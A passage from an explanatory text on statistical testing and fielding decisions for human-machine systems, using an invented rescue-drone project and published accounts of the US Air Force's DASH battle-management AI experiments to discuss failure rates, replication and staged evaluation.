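With a Bonferroni correction, only the search time result would have been significant. If the tester chooses one primary outcome in advance, that outcome needs no correction, and the others can be reported as supporting evidence. Corrections matter less for safety problems. If three operators nearly crash a drone in the same way, the tester should investigate regardless of the p-value.

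A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the tester counts every analysis, including those left out of the report. A tester who tries every combination of two ways of excluding slow operators, three measures of speed and two models has run 12 analyses, even if the report describes one. Checking the results at five points and stopping as soon as p falls below .05 also raises the false-positive rate, from 5% to about 14%.

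To prevent this, the project can write a dated plan before the first session that specifies:

- the hypotheses, including the expected direction of each effect
- the primary outcome and how to calculate it
- the number of operators and the rule for stopping
- the reasons for excluding a person or a run
- the statistical model, and any limits for an equivalence test

The tester can still run analyses that aren't in the plan. If the tester notices afterwards that the display helped mainly older operators, that is worth reporting as an idea to test on new people. Fixing the sample size in advance isn't enough by itself. The study that planned for 130 people per group did not preregister (publicly record its plan beforehand), so readers can't check whether it chose its hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data.

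### Replication

Even an experiment run exactly as planned can give a misleading result by chance, so important findings need repeating. Doane, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)*, surveyed 550 studies from a leading journal in the field. Replication was an explicit aim in 8.59% of the studies they coded. Of these replications, about a fifth repeated an earlier experiment directly, a quarter tested the same idea in a different way, and the rest repeated an experiment and added something new.

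Doane and colleagues consider this more common than in some related fields. In about three-quarters of the replications, at least one researcher had also worked on the original. Such researchers know the procedure well but may repeat its mistakes. The survey measured how often researchers attempt replications, not how often replications confirm the original results.

Small experiments need replication most, because their significant results tend to be exaggerated. If the true difference in Blocks World was 30 seconds, an experiment with 24 people and one run per treatment would reach significance only if the observed difference was about 96 seconds or more. A team that based the sample size of a replication on a 96-second difference would recruit about 46 people, and the replication would have only about a 14% chance of detecting the real 30-second difference. The team would probably find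 no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that there was no effect.

The drone project should therefore make the sample in any replication large enough to detect the smallest difference that matters to the rescue service, whatever the first experiment found. The replication could compare only the two best designs, with new operators, new search scenarios and, if possible, a different group running the sessions.

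## Deciding from the results whether to field the design

A test may show that one design is faster than another when its automation works and slower when the automation fails. Whether to field it then depends on how often the automation will fail in service, how serious each failure will be, and how sure the project team can be of both. All the drone figures below are invented.

### The highest failure rate worth accepting

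Suppose that letting the drones choose the areas saves 10 minutes per search when it works, compared with the operator choosing, and costs 120 extra minutes when it fails. If it fails with probability p, the average saving in minutes is

10 × (1 − p) − 120 × p

This reaches zero at p = 10 ÷ 130, or about 7.7%. Below that rate, letting the drones choose is faster on average. If a failure adds 10,000 minutes instead of 120, the limit falls to 10 ÷ 10,010, or about 0.1%.

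The 10 minutes is an estimate from an experiment. If its 95% confidence interval is 4 to 16 minutes, the limit could range from 4 ÷ 124 = 3.2% to 16 ÷ 136 = 11.8%, and a cautious project team would use 3.2%.

The 120-minute loss is an average that depends on the operators as well as the software. Suppose 80% of operators notice a failure and lose 20 minutes, while the other 20% miss it and lose 520. The average loss is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 520 = 120 minutes. If a better display raises the share who notice to 90%, the average loss falls to 70 minutes and the limit on the failure rate rises to 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5%. Better recovery can therefore make a design acceptable even if the software fails as often as before. But a trial with 20 operators may not reliably show this improvement, because the difference between 80% and 90% is only two people.

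An average can also hide what matters to the rescue service. With a 5% failure rate, letting the drones choose saves 10 minutes in 19 searches out of 20 and adds two hours to the other, for an average saving of 3.5 minutes. In freezing weather the walker could die in those two hours, while saving 10 minutes would rarely make a difference. Comparing how many walkers each design finds before a deadline would be more useful. If the service prefers to count a walker not found in time as a number of minutes, it should set that number in advance, like the weights in a mission score.

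### How many clean runs are enough

If a system has probability p of failing in each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A team that sees no failures in n runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

| Extra cost of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
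|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 7.7% | About 39 | About 60 |
| 1,000 minutes | 1.0% | About 300 | About 480 |
| 10,000 minutes | 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,750 |

At 20 minutes each, 3,000 searches would take 1,000 hours of an operator's time. Simulated operators would be much faster but can't show whether real people catch the software's errors.

One way around this is to test the software and the operators separately. If the serious failure happens only when the software makes an error and the operator misses it, its probability is the software's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that operators miss. Software that errs in 1% of searches and operators who miss 10% of those errors could therefore meet a 0.1% limit. Showing this would take about 300 error-free software runs and 30 operators who all catch a staged error. Each test gives about 95% confidence, but the combined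 confidence is at least 90% because either estimate could be wrong.

A test may not produce 30 successes out of 30. In a study by Reichenbach and colleagues, a fifth of the students followed a diagnostic aid the first time it gave them wrong advice. If a fifth of drone operators miss the error, the software can err in at most 0.5% of searches, which takes about 600 error-free runs to show. The staged errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones.

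The 3 ÷ n rule requires independent runs. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a trained neural network controller typically gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so running such software 3,000 times on an identical search would provide no more evidence than running it once. Varying only the walker's position isn't enough either. If the software fails on one type of terrain in 50 and the project tests 20 types chosen at random, there is about a 67% chance that the test won't include any type it fails on, however many runs are done on each.

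The count also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If a failure appears on run 500 and the programmers fix it, they need a new set of runs and can't continue from 499, unless they can show that the fix leaves the rest of the software's behaviour unchanged.

### Moving from simulation to live use

A rescue service that carries out 200 live searches a year would need 15 years to reach 3,000. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar problem with spacecraft as a "trust gap", in which operators don't trust a system enough to give it the testing that would earn their trust. Staged testing addresses this by making early failures less harmful. If a ground team searches the same areas as the drones, a failure might lose 120 minutes instead of 10,000, and the project can start with about 40 clean runs.

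Hobbs and colleagues tested software that kept a small satellite's sensor pointed near a target and away from the Sun. Before the flight they ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with the satellite's control hardware. Even if all eight hardware tests were clean, the failure rate could still have been as high as 31%. (With so few runs, 3 ÷ n is a little too high, at 37.5%.)

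Even a few such tests can find problems that can't appear in the simple simulations. The processor tests showed that the software was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between movements, and that it was calculating some of them wrongly. It makes sense to run the simple simulations many times to estimate how often the software fails, and to use a few tests like these to look for new kinds of failure.

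The satellite behaved in orbit much as it had in the ground tests. Hobbs and colleagues made this comparison after the flight, using its actual starting conditions. The result supports the accuracy of their simulators, but they had not predicted the flight. They call for criteria that a system must meet before moving to the next stage, but don't report the criteria they used for the satellite.

Their framework keeps checking the software during flight. A watchdog program predicts when the controller will perform badly, and a guardrail blocks or changes commands that would break a safety limit. In orbit, the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement after about 1,250 seconds because it had to turn away from the Sun. The watchdog's prediction had started to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes earlier. This is encouraging, but one correct warning doesn't show how often the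 watchdog would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrail's results for later work.

A guardrail could stop the drones from leaving the search area, and a watchdog could warn that the light is worse than in any earlier test. The project would have to test the warning with people too, because an operator who has been checking sightings for an hour may not be ready to take over.

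### Official guidance and the drone project's stages

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes two kinds of US military testing. Developmental testing helps engineers design a system and checks it against its technical specifications, while operational testing focuses on tactics and operating concepts. A project could easily leave questions about teamwork to operational testing, by which time changing the design is expensive.

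The Department of Defense's more recent guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), brings those questions forward to developmental testing. It includes human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (trust that matches how well the system performs) among the areas to test to avoid costly rework. It also recommends using the results to improve both the system and the plan for how people will use it. For example, if the drones choose badly only in forests, the rescue service could use that design on open hillsides and let the operator choose elsewhere.

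The department's digital and AI office (CDAO) offers a separate framework for testing how AI systems work with people. It also asks projects whether they have clear indicators for retiring a capability, which are easy to overlook while preparing for a launch. Practice may lag behind the guidance. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observed in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has concentrated on the technical system and not on how integrating it with operators affects performance.

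The table shows how the drone project could apply these ideas.

| Stage | Evidence that opens it | Result that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Software with simulated operators | The drones hold their altitude and obey recalls in tests of the machine alone | The design does worse under every plausible assumption about operators |
| Real operators in a simulator | The project has frozen the software version and written down its standard for passing | Operators recover so badly that the software already fails more often than the limit allows |
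| Live practice searches for a volunteer | The design beats the alternative in the simulator, with staged failures included | A drone ignores a recall, or fails in a way the simulator never produced |
| Real searches with a ground team covering the same areas | The design keeps its lead in live practice, and the project has about 40 clean runs | The drones miss a walker in an area they marked as searched, or fail twice in 40 searches |
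| Real searches without the extra team | About 3,000 clean runs, or separate evidence on software errors and operators' recovery that meets the same limit | An update changes what operators see or where the software makes mistakes |

Before adopting a rule such as "stop after two failures in 40 searches", the project should calculate how often it would lead to the wrong decision. The rule would stop a design with a 10% failure rate about 92% of the time, but it would also stop one with a 2% failure rate about 19% of the time. Cutting the trial to 20 searches would reduce those false alarms to 6%, but the rule would then stop the worse design only 61% of the time. Some risk of missing a bad design is reasonable when a ground team is there to limit the harm. If a failure could kill someone, a single failure should be enough to pause the trial.

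### The US Air Force's battle-management experiments

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has run two-week experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software developers build AI tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The battle managers then use the tools in simulated scenarios in Las Vegas.

| Event | Comparison | Main published result |
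|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Battle managers without the tools, then with them | Teams made decisions seven times faster with the tools |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | People alone and people with the tools | Software produced 10 options in about 8 seconds; people produced 3 in about 16 minutes |
| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | People and AI tools | 97% of the best tool's options were viable, against 48% of people's |
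| Combined event, May 2026 | One operator's recollection of work before and with the tools | Five or six tasks in the time one used to take |
| Latest DASH, announced September 2026 | Runs without the tools and runs with them | No performance figures |

DASH 1 produced the clearest result for people and software working together. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reported that the team's average decision time fell seven-fold and that the software's errors were "on par with human error". Everyone worked first without the tools and then with them on a similar scenario, so practice could explain part of the gain, though a seven-fold improvement is probably too large to come from practice alone.

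#### Eight seconds against 16 minutes

In DASH 2, the task was to choose the best weapon for each target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software gave recommendations in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times more options than people alone and matched their accuracy. A single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

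Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, was more cautious. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the figures of 8 seconds and 16 minutes but added that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, a tool might recommend an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The claim of equal accuracy could still be true, because the people's options may have been flawed just as often. But in that case, equal accuracy is a weak argument for using the software's options without checking them.

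Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times faster per option than people. That figure compares the software alone with people alone, so it doesn't measure how much faster people would be when using the software. Claude expected that a person would still have to check the options and make the decision. If checking took one minute per option (an invented figure), a team using the software would have ten checked options in just over 10 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for people to write three. The team would reach a checked set of options about 1.6 times as fast and would have more to choose from.

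Checking would be a much larger problem with the most productive tools. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Even at ten seconds per solution, one person would need almost 17 hours to check one tool's output. The software would have to rank its solutions well enough that people could safely ignore most of them, so the accuracy of the top few matters more than the total number.

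Claude blamed the errors partly on the two-week schedule, which was too short to build in all the necessary checks. This is a fair defence of the software as a prototype.

#### Viable options: 97% against 48%

DASH 3 gave people and AI tools more complicated planning problems, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best one reached 97%.

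The gap is large, but the comparison favours the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, explained some of the reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar information beforehand, but the company behind the best tool had reorganised the data and translated the written instructions for its software. The "less than a minute" doesn't include the time this preparation took.

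Comparing the best tool with typical human performance also exaggerates the difference. Seven teams built tools. If all seven tools were really 80% accurate and the evaluators scored 30 options from each, the best would score nearly 90% on average, just by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but a fair comparison would include every tool's score or a retest of the winner on new problems.

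The experiment also may not show whether the developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit hosting the experiment, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that weather was an important part of DASH 3. Because of limits in the simulation, though, people introduced the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. That doesn't test whether the software accounts for cloud blinding an infrared sensor.

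Ohlund also said that the team had observed no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant outputs. Nobody can work out how rare hallucinations are without knowing how many outputs the team checked. If the team checked 60, the rate could still be as high as 5%.

Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in developing a plan. The results are a good reason to continue development and testing, and the Air Force has used them that way.

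#### Combining the tools

The combined event of May 2026 linked three kinds of tool, often from different companies. One identified possible actions, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third built complete plans. Errors can accumulate across the chain. If each tool is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. The accuracy of the whole chain therefore matters more than that of any one tool, but the Air Force has not published it.

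Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, quoted an operator who said that a week earlier a task had taken 50 minutes to an hour, and that the team could now do five or six tasks with the tool's help. This estimate covers the team's performance and not just the machine's, but it comes from one person. The operators had also practiced for a week, while developers sitting behind them changed the software in response to their comments. This is a sensible way to improve a tool, but to measure the improvement, the Air Force would then have to freeze the software and test it with new operators.

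Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that the analysis was still under way but that initial trends showed much faster decisions. According to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the next DASH included runs with and without the tools. Researchers also collected workload data. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that these data support the view that Air Force and Space Force staff face similar decision problems. That finding could help the two services share tools, but it doesn't show how much the tools reduce workload.

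#### The evidence a fielding decision would need

The published accounts are mostly press releases and interviews, and none gives the number of crews in each condition or how much their results varied. Those details could change how far the headline figures should be trusted. For example, if the 97% in DASH 3 means 32 viable options out of 33, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to almost 100%, compared with about 94% to 99% if it means 291 out of 300. Even the second interval would be too narrow if many of the options came from the same few problems.

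The Air Force evidently meant to study the team as well as the software. In its call for proposals for the course-of-action experiment, reposted on the procurement site BidNet Direct, it asked how quickly and accurately people and machines decide together, how many opportunities they miss and how confident the operator is in the result. The Department of War also reported that researchers collected data on workload and teaming in DASH 2. Publishing those results would be more useful than another comparison of the software's speed with people's.

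No published account describes a trial in which the experimenters deliberately made a tool fail. Experimenters could mix plausible but flawed plans into the tool's output, such as a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day, and count how many the operators approve. If 60 operators each saw one such plan and none approved it, the approval rate would probably be below 5%. If 12 approved it, the Air Force would know that operators were approving about one flawed plan in five, and could weigh the consequences of those mistakes against the time the tool saves.
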